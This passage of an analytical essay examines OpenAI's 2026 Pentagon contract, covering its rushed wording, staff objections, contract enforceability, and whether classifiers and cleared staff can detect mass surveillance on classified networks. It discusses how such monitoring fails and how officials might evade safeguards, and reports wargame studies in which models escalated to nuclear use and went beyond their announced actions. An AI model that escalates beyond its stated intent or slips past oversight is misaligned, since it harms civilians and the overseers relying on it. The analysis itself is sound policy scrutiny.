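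The engineering also depends on the wording, because engineers who build a filter against domestic surveillance need to know what counts as surveillance. Friday's contract restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information", which might not include location records that anyone can buy. A filter based on that wording could have allowed a request to use purchased records to identify people who had attended a protest. Monday's wording was meant to exclude such a request, so the engineers could hardly have finished the filter before the lawyers settled the definition.

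OpenAI rushed the terms of the Friday contract as well as the announcement. It presented the new language as a way to make its principles "as clear as possible", and Altman's apology focused on communication. Only the announcement would have been rushed if the Friday contract had already ruled out the use of purchased data, but Axios notes that the earlier text would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data available to the Pentagon. Mulligan's answer on Saturday suggests the same.

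OpenAI could have found this gap before the weekend of criticism, because Amodei had complained publicly about purchased data the day before OpenAI signed. thezvi reports that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, but it could still have read what Anthropic had published.

Altman compared the amendment to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, watching how people use it and improving it. The method worked quite well here because OpenAI had published an excerpt, critics found the problem in a weekend, and nobody had yet used the models on a classified network. It will work less well once the models are running on one, because few of those critics will be able to see what goes wrong.

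### What OpenAI's own people said

Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to the terms themselves. Kahn reports that Gao criticised the company for accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to suggest further limits. Gao wrote this before the amendment. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, also posted before the amendment, writing on Monday morning that "i personally don't think this deal was worth it". He later said he was "incredibly proud" to work at a place where people could speak their minds.

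Noam Brown was more willing to accept the company's assurances. Fortune (2026) reported that over the weekend he relayed Mulligan's assurance that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of American law that generally governs covert intelligence gathering. The published excerpt contained no such exclusion and included a paragraph about "intelligence activities". After the amendment, Brown accepted that the new wording dealt with legal surveillance, but TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* quotes his wider point that "the world should not have to rely on trust in AI labs". His weekend assurance illustrates the problem, because even an OpenAI researcher was passing on a colleague's word about what the contract covered.

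Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, asked for "independent legal counsel" to analyse the new wording. She later reposted legal analyses both for and against OpenAI's reading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that other staff wanted independent lawyers to review the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. This request seems sensible, because lawyers with the necessary clearances could check the terms without making the whole contract public.

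Barak defended the deal during Altman's question session, saying he had the impression that people at Anthropic "had unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff". He thought technology companies would always depend somewhat on how the Pentagon interpreted the terms. If he is right, hasty wording did less damage than it appears, and more depends on the technical safeguards. According to Business Insider's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying*, he also wrote that OpenAI's contract "quite likely" gave more guarantees on surveillance and autonomous weapons than Anthropic had ever had, but conceded that he did not know all the details of Anthropic's contract.

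Caitlin Kalinowski announced her resignation on 7 March, five days after the amendment. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Fortune, 2026). In a later post, she said the announcement of the Pentagon deal "was rushed without the guardrails defined" and called this "a governance concern first and foremost", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal*.

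Better wording could not fully answer that complaint, because a company that reaches acceptable terms only after a public outcry still has a faulty way of making decisions. The amendment also dealt with only one of her two issues. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, welcomed it as a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it "does not address autonomous weapons concerns".

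OpenAI responded to coverage of her departure by saying that she had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division and "was also not a researcher" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026). This correction matters for counting how many researchers objected, but it has little bearing on whether three days was long enough.

More people at OpenAI may have been uncomfortable with the pace than opposed to defence work. The anonymous employee who spoke to CNN said many colleagues recognised the need to support the government in its competition with China but felt the company had rushed such an important contract. That is one person's impression of a large workforce, though Altman's apologies suggest he had heard similar complaints.

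### The Pentagon's demand for speed

The pressure for speed came from the top of the Pentagon. An official told Axios that Hegseth and the president had mandated giving soldiers "decision superiority", the ability to make better and faster decisions than an enemy. In its January strategy memo, the department told officials to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to a commentary on longform.social. Michael's slogan that speed defines victory reflects the same priority.

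There is a good argument behind the slogan. If an enemy's staff can plan an attack in an hour and one's own staff needs a day to respond, caution gets people killed. Soldiers who die because a useful tool arrived late don't appear in any report on AI safety, so they are easy to undercount. The Pentagon also had a more immediate reason to want a second supplier, as any army would in its position. The only frontier model on its classified networks came from a company it no longer trusted, and the United States was about to go to war with Iran. The strikes began within hours of the OpenAI deal.

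These are reasons to adopt AI quickly, but they don't explain why OpenAI had to sign that Friday. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and OpenAI's models reportedly weren't ready to replace it. Soldiers would have had the same tools the next day if OpenAI had spent another two weeks on the terms.

Altman said that the department had made no threats, explicit or implicit. He said he had hurried because he wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI industry before the government tried to coerce or even nationalise a lab. If the deal led to de-escalation, he wrote, "we will look like geniuses", and if it didn't, people would go on describing OpenAI as "rushed and uncareful". The Pentagon confirmed Anthropic's designation on 4 March, so by Altman's own standard the decision failed, at least in the short run.

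Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, has questioned whether the rapid deployment of AI is compromising rigorous testing, according to IBTimes UK. He used to direct Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into the analysis of drone footage, so he is hardly an opponent of military AI.

Simple statistics support his concern. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that a model misidentifies a building less than once in a thousand attempts. Even if the model makes no mistakes in testing, the army needs about 3,000 trials, because the highest error rate consistent with a clean record is roughly three divided by the number of trials. If the model makes a single error, the army has to run more. Somebody has to establish the right answer in each trial, and the trials have to resemble the war in which soldiers will use the model. The army can hire more testers, but it can't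 shorten the testing much without accepting more uncertainty.

On paper, the Pentagon has not abandoned testing. The excerpt that OpenAI published requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. But a chatbot that summarises intelligence for an officer choosing targets may not count as such a system, even though its errors could be just as deadly.

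### What a real check would need

A check can stop a lab only if the lab decides in advance what would count as failure. In his Thursday memo, Altman set conditions for an acceptable contract, including the red lines and the restriction to the cloud, but he apparently wrote them when a rough framework with the Pentagon already existed. OpenAI still had no public criteria for technical readiness.

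Somebody also has to be responsible for the decision, preferably somebody other than the negotiator. When OpenAI explained the deal, it did not say who had approved it. Altman later took responsibility, calling the rush "one thing I think I did wrong", but he had also handled the talks with Michael. A person who has just spent three days reaching an agreement is badly placed to reject it. The safety teams were due to meet on Friday, and it is unclear what they advised or whether they could have blocked the deal.

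The people checking the decision need evidence while it can still make a difference. OpenAI's staff heard a summary of the likely terms a few hours before the announcement, and the public saw an excerpt the day after. OpenAI says that government rules prevent it from publishing the full contract, and Bullock said that nobody could tell how firm the limits were without reading all of it. The Intercept later obtained the 27 February document, but the government had blacked out the whole section on testing and refining models for national security. Most of this evidence came too late, and none of it showed how well the safeguards worked. A review by independent lawyers before signing would probably have taken a week or so and caught the gap on purchased data.

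OpenAI could have said no. It had refused classified work before, and Altman said that Pentagon officials were "genuinely surprised we were willing to consider" it this time, so a refusal would presumably not have shocked them. The officials also agreed to change the terms three days later, which suggests that they might have agreed to wait over the weekend. This is not certain, because by Monday the public backlash had put the deal at risk and given them a reason to be flexible.

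Saying no became harder after OpenAI signed. Altman acknowledged that a future legal dispute could lead the government to designate OpenAI a supply-chain risk too, which he said "clearly exposes us to some risk". On the Friday, before it signed, OpenAI could have asked for more time when it had no classified contract to break and no soldiers relied on its models.

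## Whether safeguards can work on a classified network

A few more weeks in February would have helped OpenAI only if a lab can build safeguards that work on a classified network. OpenAI says it can. Apart from the contract, it relies on running the models only in the cloud, keeping their safety training, running classifiers that check what users ask, placing cleared engineers with the customer, and keeping cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It claims that this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

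OpenAI expects to see things on a classified network that Anthropic and Google apparently can't. Anthropic told a court that it could not monitor its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. According to The Next Web, Google can't see the queries, the outputs or the resulting decisions on a network cut off from its own systems. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in October, has made a similar complaint.

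### What each safeguard can catch

Cloud-only deployment lets OpenAI run its other safeguards, and OpenAI argues that it also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device itself. But a weapons system includes a lot of software that can run far from the weapon. Shoker writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that "the least AIish component of the AI weapons system is the trigger". A model in a data centre could sort reports and rank targets for a system that carries out the remaining steps. OpenAI's red line forbids using its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons, and Shoker expects the company to allow its models in such a system if they do something other than direct it.

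The cloud restriction also covers only what OpenAI supplies under this contract. Shoker cites a Bloomberg report from February that a Pentagon drone-swarm trial was using OpenAI's open-source models, apparently to turn spoken orders into digital commands. Anyone can download such a model and run it without OpenAI's servers, classifiers or engineers. A spokesperson said the trial would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policy, but OpenAI can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer.

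Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and it works best when the request is plainly bad by itself. A model will probably refuse to list journalists to harass, but it will probably merge two spreadsheets of names, whatever the user wants them for. The AI tax auditors that Barak imagined have the same problem, since each of them receives a file that looks proper.

A classifier can block a suspicious prompt or flag it for a person to read. Engineers can usually change a classifier faster than they can retrain a large model, so it is the obvious tool when they discover a new kind of misuse. Updates are harder on a classified network because real prompts can't leave it. Either cleared staff improve the classifier inside the network, or their colleagues outside work from invented examples. The customer presumably also has to allow each new version onto the network.

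Forward-deployed engineers may notice things that never appear in a prompt, such as a new project that nobody wants to describe. But they can't read every query, since a million would take one person about four working years at thirty seconds each. They also depend on the customer to show them what it is doing, and a reader of Barak's post pointed out that officials trying to defeat the safeguards wouldn't tell the engineers.

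OpenAI promises that the safety researchers will help improve the systems over time, but it doesn't explain whether they will approve new uses, read samples of queries or just receive summaries. The difference matters because researchers who approve new uses can stop one, rather than find out about it afterwards in a monthly summary.

### Barak's case for imperfect monitoring

At first Barak put some weight on the terms of the deal. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes him saying that the department had not asked OpenAI to support analysis of bulk data on Americans, and that the agreement "does not permit it". By 3 March, in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, he was putting more weight on safeguards and monitoring than on the contract language.

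He admits that no safety stack is perfect, but thinks this one doesn't need to be. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Watching a whole population with a language model takes a very large number of queries.
2. The safeguards have some chance of catching each query.
3. The more queries there are, the smaller the chance that every one of them gets through.

Therefore safeguards that would often miss a single misuse can still expose a mass surveillance programme.

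Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes how an official could use a language model to find a dissident's supporters in a huge database of messages. Searching for the dissident's name would miss people who avoid writing it, but a model could read all the messages for their meaning and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Scoring a whole country this way would take many millions of queries.

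In this respect, surveillance is easier to stop than a biological attack, for which a terrorist might need only one good answer. A patient attacker could still succeed if safeguards blocked 99% of attempts to get help with a pathogen. But a loyalty score needs queries about the whole country, so blocking 99% of them would limit the score to about 1% of the population, and somebody at OpenAI would presumably notice the blocked queries.

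The first premise, though, holds only when the model itself reads the data. If officials use the model to help them write ordinary analysis software, that software can process any number of records with no further queries, and OpenAI would have only the handful of programming requests to examine.

Barak also thinks labs should handle surveillance in much the same way as help with bioweapons and cyberattacks. A lab runs evaluations to find out how much its model could help someone do harm, adds mitigations such as filters and refusals, tests whether they hold, and reports on the risk. The evaluations, at least, seem feasible. Barak cites work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can de-anonymise unstructured data on a large scale, and a lab could measure how well each new model does this.

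He knows that a lab can't report everything it does in a classified setting, but argues that it "can and should at least be public about the process". He is confident that researchers can learn to measure these risks given enough time, but less confident that they will have it.

### When surveillance looks like ordinary work

Readers of Barak's post worried that officials might find ways around the safeguards. He replied that such problems were real but familiar from biological and cyber risks, and that an official running mass surveillance would have to get around the safeguards repeatedly without anyone noticing.

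A commenter then raised what I think is the harder problem.

This commenter thinks evasion matters less than the possibility that surveillance is "simply indistinguishable from innocuous use", because without context it looks like ordinary data analysis. Instructions for making a pathogen more contagious are dangerous whoever asks for them, but instructions for matching two lists of addresses are dangerous only if somebody plans to misuse the matches, and the prompt may contain no evidence of that plan for a classifier to detect.

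The commenter accepted that a lab might detect surveillance from large-scale patterns of use. But a lab has to keep records to find patterns over time, and the commenters assumed that OpenAI would work under zero data retention, keeping no record of queries or answers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention such an arrangement. Barak listed zero data retention among the issues that were "real but not new to us", so he doesn't seem to have disputed the assumption. The commenter thought it "rough" that OpenAI would make its first real attempt at this kind of detection in a classified setting, with little legal recourse if it turned out to be harder than Barak expected.

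An invented example shows where the two disagree. Suppose a Pentagon network handles 1,000,000 innocent queries and 5,000 surveillance queries, and the classifier has a 0.1% chance of flagging each query, innocent or not. The chance that it misses all 5,000 surveillance queries is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that it flags at least one is over 99%, as Barak's argument implies.

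But it also flags about 1,000 innocent queries, so only 5 of about 1,005 flags are true, or about one in 200. One in 200 of all queries was surveillance, so the reviewer learns nothing from a flag. At five minutes each, she could read all the flagged queries in about two working weeks. But if the classifier can't distinguish surveillance queries from innocent ones because they look alike, she probably can't either.

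Now suppose the classifier flags 20% of the surveillance queries and still only 0.1% of the innocent ones. Half of the flagged queries are then surveillance, so a reviewer who checks a few will almost certainly find some. The table also includes a case in between, with a classifier that is poor but not useless.

| Surveillance queries flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
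|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.4% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

At a flag rate of 0.4%, a single flag is still nearly worthless. But if all 5,000 surveillance queries come from one office, that office would get about 20 flags, compared with about five for an innocent office of the same size. An innocent office would get 20 or more by chance less than one time in a million, so anyone counting flags by office would have a very good reason to investigate.

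This is the best version of Barak's argument, and it shows why data retention matters. A lab could perhaps keep a count of flags without keeping the queries, but if the count looked suspicious, nobody could go back and read what the office had asked. An office that matches personal records for a legitimate reason, such as renewing security clearances, might also collect many flags, and OpenAI would have to take the Pentagon's word that the work was legitimate.

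OpenAI could catch more surveillance by making the classifier stricter, but it would then flag more innocent work. If the classifier flagged 2% of innocent queries, the reviewer would have 20,000 false alarms to read, which is most of a year's work. If it blocked those queries instead, the users who sent them would get no answer. One commenter expected the government to complain about any safeguard that interfered with lawful activity. The appeals court counted Claude's refusals at one agency against Anthropic.

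Barak's argument therefore works only if, in addition to his second premise, either the safeguards are noticeably more likely to flag a surveillance query than an innocent one, or somebody can see how the flags cluster. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether either is true.

Barak conceded much of this. He agreed that surveillance was not "completely familiar" territory and would require different methods from biological and cyber risks, and said he had meant only that the same general process would apply. He also pointed out that cyber misuse already poses a similar problem, because valid and malicious coding requests are hard to tell apart. This is some reason to think that labs can make progress. He was glad OpenAI was not yet serving the intelligence agencies, since surveillance might be harder to distinguish from their normal work.

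The commenter then asked Barak for the probability that OpenAI would prevent domestic mass surveillance if the Pentagon were acting in bad faith and planned to carry it out by legal means. The commenter thought even 50% would be "a big stretch". Barak doesn't appear to have given a figure.

The commenter was right to ask whether Barak was assuming good faith. Monitoring of the kind OpenAI describes could work quite well against a rogue analyst who uses the model to spy on an ex-wife, because the Pentagon's own managers want to catch him and can supply the context that OpenAI lacks. But if the managers ordered the programme themselves, the people who control the building, the network and the engineers' access all have a reason to hide it, and monitoring could hardly work at all. Barak's fears about democracy are mostly about abuses ordered from above.

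### Wrong answers to permitted questions

Safeguards against forbidden uses don't help when a model gives a bad answer to a question the contract allows. Nearly all the evidence on how models behave in military settings comes from simulations.

The most detailed recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

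Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual action. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and it chose without seeing the opponent's choice. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's cases. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting line, in about 7% of its choices.

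The most relevant finding for a staged approach is that two models' good behaviour in mild conditions was a poor guide to their behaviour in harsh ones. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost to every rival. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very restrained. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at the middle and upper levels of escalation, 60% to 70% of its actions went further than it had announced.

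Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human ratings, although he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. If he is right, the training still had some effect under a deadline, when GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets and never chose all-out war. That is a little reassuring about safety training, but such strikes would still endanger people living near the targets.

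The study has serious limits. Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics, and labs have since replaced the models. He built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The rules also reward escalation, because the side that escalates more in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory wins the game. How a model plays to win such a game may not show how it would advise a general. Payne also says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

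However, earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models ran the military or foreign policy of simulated nations. All five escalated to some degree at first. The models took peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally took violent or even nuclear action for no obvious reason.

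A later study found similar results in 12 newer models. It also concludes that nobody currently has a way to verify whether a model will escalate catastrophically in military use.

Consistency is also a problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. An officer who gets a sensible plan once can't assume he would get the same plan again.

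*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on more conventional military decisions than those in a nuclear crisis. Commercial models that run on their makers' servers scored above 0.65 for decision quality even in highly complex scenarios, while small models designed for devices in the field scored below 0.25 in all but the simplest. This gives OpenAI a second argument for cloud-only deployment, because the kind of model it keeps off drones would also make the worst decisions there. But all the models did best in conventional wars between states, whereas American forces have spent much of the past few decades fighting much weaker enemies, often in cities. The models' decisions got worse in cities, and in 71 scenarios where one side was far stronger than the other, they often abandoned military doctrine altogether.

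Being more capable doesn't make newer models reliable in every way that matters here. The three models Payne tested still escalated readily, though they were much newer than GPT-4 and Claude 2, which Rivera and colleagues tested.

### Hundreds of targets and little time

The usual answer to worries about reliability is that a human will check the model's suggestions. IBTimes UK reports that Shoker doubts this works when AI selects hundreds of targets and time is short.

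An invented example illustrates her point. Suppose a model suggests 300 targets, 3% of them wrongly, and three officers have eight hours to review the list. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, because somebody has to look at recent images and find out who lives next door, they need 100 hours and have 24. They can check 72 targets properly and approve the rest unchecked, or spend less than five minutes on each target. If they choose the 72 at random, they will check only about two of the nine mistakes on average.

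A better model doesn't fully solve this. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, an officer sees 99 good suggestions for every bad one and may stop checking carefully. Shoker notes that armies are still working out how to test for such over-reliance in teams of people and machines. Experts also disagree on what "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control" requires in practice, so a contract that requires human oversight can still result in an officer clicking "approve" every few seconds.

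The army can make thorough review possible by adding officers, shortening the list of targets or allowing more time. Each option gives up some of the speed the army wanted from the model. A commander might still reasonably accept a smaller gain and have the model prepare the evidence for twenty targets a day, which officers then check thoroughly. Shoker's argument counts against using AI to produce targets faster than people can review them, but much less against using it to help people review them.

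### What one stage can teach the next

A staged approach depends on a lab learning something at each stage that helps it decide about the next. On a classified network, the staff who see the results may not be allowed to describe them to the colleagues who make that decision. Outside researchers will see even less, and as Shoker points out, the confusion and disinformation of a war zone make it hard to find out what happened at all.

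A lack of detected misuse is also hard to interpret. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 20% chance that somebody would use its models for a forbidden programme in the first year, and then saw no sign of one. If its monitoring would have caught such a programme 95% of the time, the chance that one exists falls to about 1%. If the monitoring would have caught it half the time, which the sceptical commenter considered optimistic, the chance falls only to 11%. If it would have caught it 5% of the time, the chance is still 19%, and OpenAI has learned almost nothing.

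A stage with no reported problems can justify a more sensitive one only if the lab knows how well its monitoring works. Cleared staff could test this by entering harmless queries that imitate surveillance and counting how many the classifier flags. The government might release the resulting percentage more readily than real prompts. The test would be useful only to the extent that the imitations resemble real surveillance queries, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it runs any such tests.

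Reliability is easier to measure at the early stages, where mistakes matter least, than at the late ones. If a model predicts that an air base will run out of a spare part, the base will know within a month whether the model was right. Military planning rarely has a single correct answer, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points out, and few benchmarks test how models behave in it. After an air strike on a building that a model identified as a weapons store, it may be hard to check whether the model was right, because the building is rubble and the people who knew what was in it may be dead.

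Payne's results suggest that this evidence won't automatically carry over. OpenAI would learn little from a year of accurate parts forecasts about how the same model would advise a commander who has an hour to act. To find out, OpenAI would have to run realistic exercises with deadlines, incomplete information and officers free to ignore the model, then compare their decisions with those of officers working without it.

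A lab can still learn useful things from the unclassified stage. On ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI could study how often staff accept a wrong summary and how many false alarms its classifiers raise on honest personnel work, if its arrangement with the Pentagon lets it keep the necessary records. It could also publish much of what it found. Those lessons would come too late for the classified agreement, but they could inform a decision about the NSA.

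## What the contracts allow and who can enforce them

If OpenAI's monitoring caught the Pentagon crossing a red line, the company would need a contractual right to stop it. OpenAI has published only a few paragraphs of the agreement. Outsiders know Google's terms only from press reports.

### What OpenAI's clauses allow

The table sets out the main clauses that OpenAI published, with the words that decide how far each one reaches.

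| Clause | What it bars | What it leaves open | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Illegal uses | Anything legal that no other clause forbids | "all lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | Directing a weapon alone where the rules require human control | Directing one where no rule requires it; helping a person to direct one | "independently", "requires" |
| Private information, 27 February | Unlimited monitoring of Americans' private information | Monitoring within legal limits; use of public data | "unconstrained", "private" |
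| Domestic surveillance, 2 March | Deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data | Information about Americans that turns up by accident; surveillance of foreigners | "intentionally" |
| Domestic policing | Law enforcement inside the United States | Whatever the laws on military policing permit | "except" |

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government contract law at George Washington University, discusses OpenAI's Pentagon contract in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). She writes that the excerpt, on its face, gives OpenAI no separate right to prohibit a lawful use, the kind of right Anthropic had wanted. She still sees some value in a contract that repeats the law, because OpenAI couldn't normally sue over someone else's constitutional rights but could complain that the Pentagon had broken a promise to OpenAI.

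The permission also requires use to be consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The published text doesn't define either phrase. OpenAI could therefore argue that testing a model before each new kind of task is such a protocol. The Pentagon could reply that the protocols meant are its own, and that an urgent operation is an operational requirement.

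The weapons clause takes its limits from rules that the Pentagon largely writes. The main one, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike. A commander might satisfy the directive while sending a drone into a ten-kilometre square for an hour with orders to attack any tank it finds. If so, the clause would not forbid the mission, though OpenAI's separate refusal to put models on drones would probably be an obstacle.

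The surveillance terms of 27 February did not rule out the use of purchased data. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) that the terms did not cover public information either, and the word "unconstrained" implies that they allowed some monitoring of private information.

The 2 March amendment to OpenAI's contract is an improvement. It explicitly addresses purchased data, and it records how "the Department understands" the limit, which would make it harder for officials to claim later that they had read it differently.

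The word "intentionally" weakens the prohibition. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition", because whether a use complies could depend on how officials describe it. For example, a military analyst might ask the model to summarise a foreign arms dealer's intercepted calls. If some of the callers are American, the summary would include their names and what they said. The analyst would then have a file on several Americans, even though nobody set out to watch them. Before the amendment, Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, had already objected that Executive Order 12333, which OpenAI's contract cites, lets agencies collect communications abroad even when they pick up Americans' data along the way (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

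Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance in the contract to include foreseeable by-products or having the Pentagon adopt procedures for handling them. OpenAI's published terms contain neither such a definition nor such procedures.

She also questions the amendment's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws". They could reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. She thinks the rest of the agreement favours the narrower reading, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what the law requires. The sentence about purchased data is some evidence against her view, because buying that data was legal and the Pentagon still agreed not to use it to track Americans.

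### Google's "should not"

Google's agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly states that the technology "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. OpenAI's surveillance terms use "shall not" instead.

In a contract, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "should" often expresses only an expectation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts, has traditionally defined "shall" as an imperative and "should" as a course to follow "unless inappropriate for a particular circumstance". If a court read Google's contract that way, an official could depart from the limit by explaining why the circumstances were unusual, as they often are in war. But the definition might not apply to Google's agreement, and a judge could still find a duty if the surrounding clauses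 treated the limit as one.

It is also unclear whether the human oversight condition, which makes sense for weapons, applies to surveillance. If it does, the Pentagon could monitor the whole country as long as an appropriate person supervised. IBTimes UK reports that Google's restriction on autonomous weapons expressly covers target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses don't mention.

According to IBTimes UK, Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind, told the BBC that the company apparently can't veto or direct what the Pentagon does with its models. If he is right, a firmer verb in the contract would give Google better grounds to complain after a breach but no power to prevent one.

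### Which version of the law counts

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limits by changing the rules later. This matters most for the Pentagon's own policies because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, the department can rewrite those at any time but can't change a statute.

The published text supports OpenAI only in part. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, which Washington Technology takes as a sign that the parties meant that version. But the date appears in the sentence about testing, while the sentence that bars autonomous weapons depends on what "Department policy requires" and gives no date. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control next year, the old testing rules might still bind it while the ban covered less. The surveillance amendment has no such date either, since the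 only years in it are parts of the names of laws.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) draws on 150 years of Supreme Court decisions to argue that "lawful purposes" means lawful at the time of the action, whatever the law was when the contract was signed. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, has said the company intended the phrase to mean the law at signing, but Astral Codex Ten replies that contract law doesn't usually work this way. OpenAI would have a much better case if the Pentagon had put the same intention in writing. The Pentagon may have done so in a clause that outsiders haven't seen, and as Charlie Bullock points out, they can't judge the limits without the full text.

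### Ending the contract

OpenAI says that if the government breached the contract, it could terminate, "as with any contract". But government contracts differ from most others. Tillipman has written that, with limited exceptions, a contractor can't terminate just because the government has broken the terms. Under the standard rules, Tillipman explains, the contractor usually has to keep working while it pursues its claim, and if it wins, it usually gets money. The government can end the contract whenever it finds this convenient.

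Those rules may not apply to OpenAI. The Pentagon made its 2025 deals with the four labs as "other transactions", agreements for research and prototypes that fall outside the standard contracting rules. In March the public didn't know whether the classified deal was one too. The records Biddle obtained suggest that it was, because they consist of the 2025 agreements and later amendments to them, and include OpenAI's contract for classified networks. Under an other transaction, a company has only the termination rights it negotiated. OpenAI may have negotiated good ones, but it hasn't published them, or any terms on how much notice it must give or how long the Pentagon would have to correct a breach.

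Even a strong right to withdraw has limited use. By the time OpenAI found a forbidden use, proved it and withdrew, the surveillance or the strike would already have happened. The government might also keep using the model anyway. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

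Enforcement is even more complicated when a defence contractor builds a lab's model into its own product. Some limits on the model's use may be in the contractor's agreement with the lab and others in its agreement with the Pentagon. The lab may then be able to hold only the contractor to account for a particular use.

### Barak's shared understanding

Boaz Barak thinks people have spent too much effort parsing the contract wording. In his view, the important part of a contract is a shared understanding of what the models will and won't do. He quoted Thomas Jefferson's remark that executing the laws matters more than making them.

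He is surely right about most contracts. Officials generally do what they think they agreed to, and few of them reread the clauses before starting work. A reader on LessWrong disagreed, citing a dispute over a broken dishwasher. The reader and a landlord had both understood that the landlord would fix it. When the landlord didn't, the reader was very glad the lease included legal remedies. The reader also saw no reason to expect good faith from the department, given how it had treated Anthropic.

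The same reader argued that unclear wording hurts OpenAI more than the Pentagon. While the two sides disagree, the Pentagon can keep using the model, and OpenAI has to decide whether to terminate the contract and risk losing in court. Suppose OpenAI would owe $1 billion in damages (an invented figure) if it terminated and lost. At a 20% chance of losing, the expected cost is $200 million, which is the most the 2025 contract could have been worth. At 50%, it is $500 million. A company might still terminate over a serious abuse, but it would probably tolerate many doubtful cases first.

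Barak answered that a dispute was very unlikely to reach court, and that if the government did attempt mass surveillance, a lawsuit would be a good way to expose it. His point about exposure is reasonable, though a judge might keep much of a classified case sealed. His prediction looks weaker after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which reached court within weeks, although that case was about the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic rather than a breach of contract.

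The shared understanding will also be lost when the officials who talked to Altman in February leave, because their successors will have only the text. Barak himself observed that governments change, and that a later one could misuse a tool its predecessor used well. The wording even affects the technical safeguards that Barak prefers to rely on. The reader pointed out that if the contract doesn't forbid officials to trick a model past its safeguards, they can do it legally.

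### The disputed clause on refusals

In September 2026, The Intercept reported on the version of the contract that calls for "minimal refusal rates", which made the Pentagon's attitude to those safeguards clearer. OpenAI says it rejected that language in a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the released copy was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation.

But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government also signed a separate page on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the document. A Pentagon official suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing".

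The signed page and the first confirmation are evidence against OpenAI. The denial is evidence in its favor, because denying a clause that the same lawsuit could expose would be a foolish risk. Somebody at the Pentagon may have released the wrong file. As of early December, neither side appears to have released a signed text that would settle the matter.

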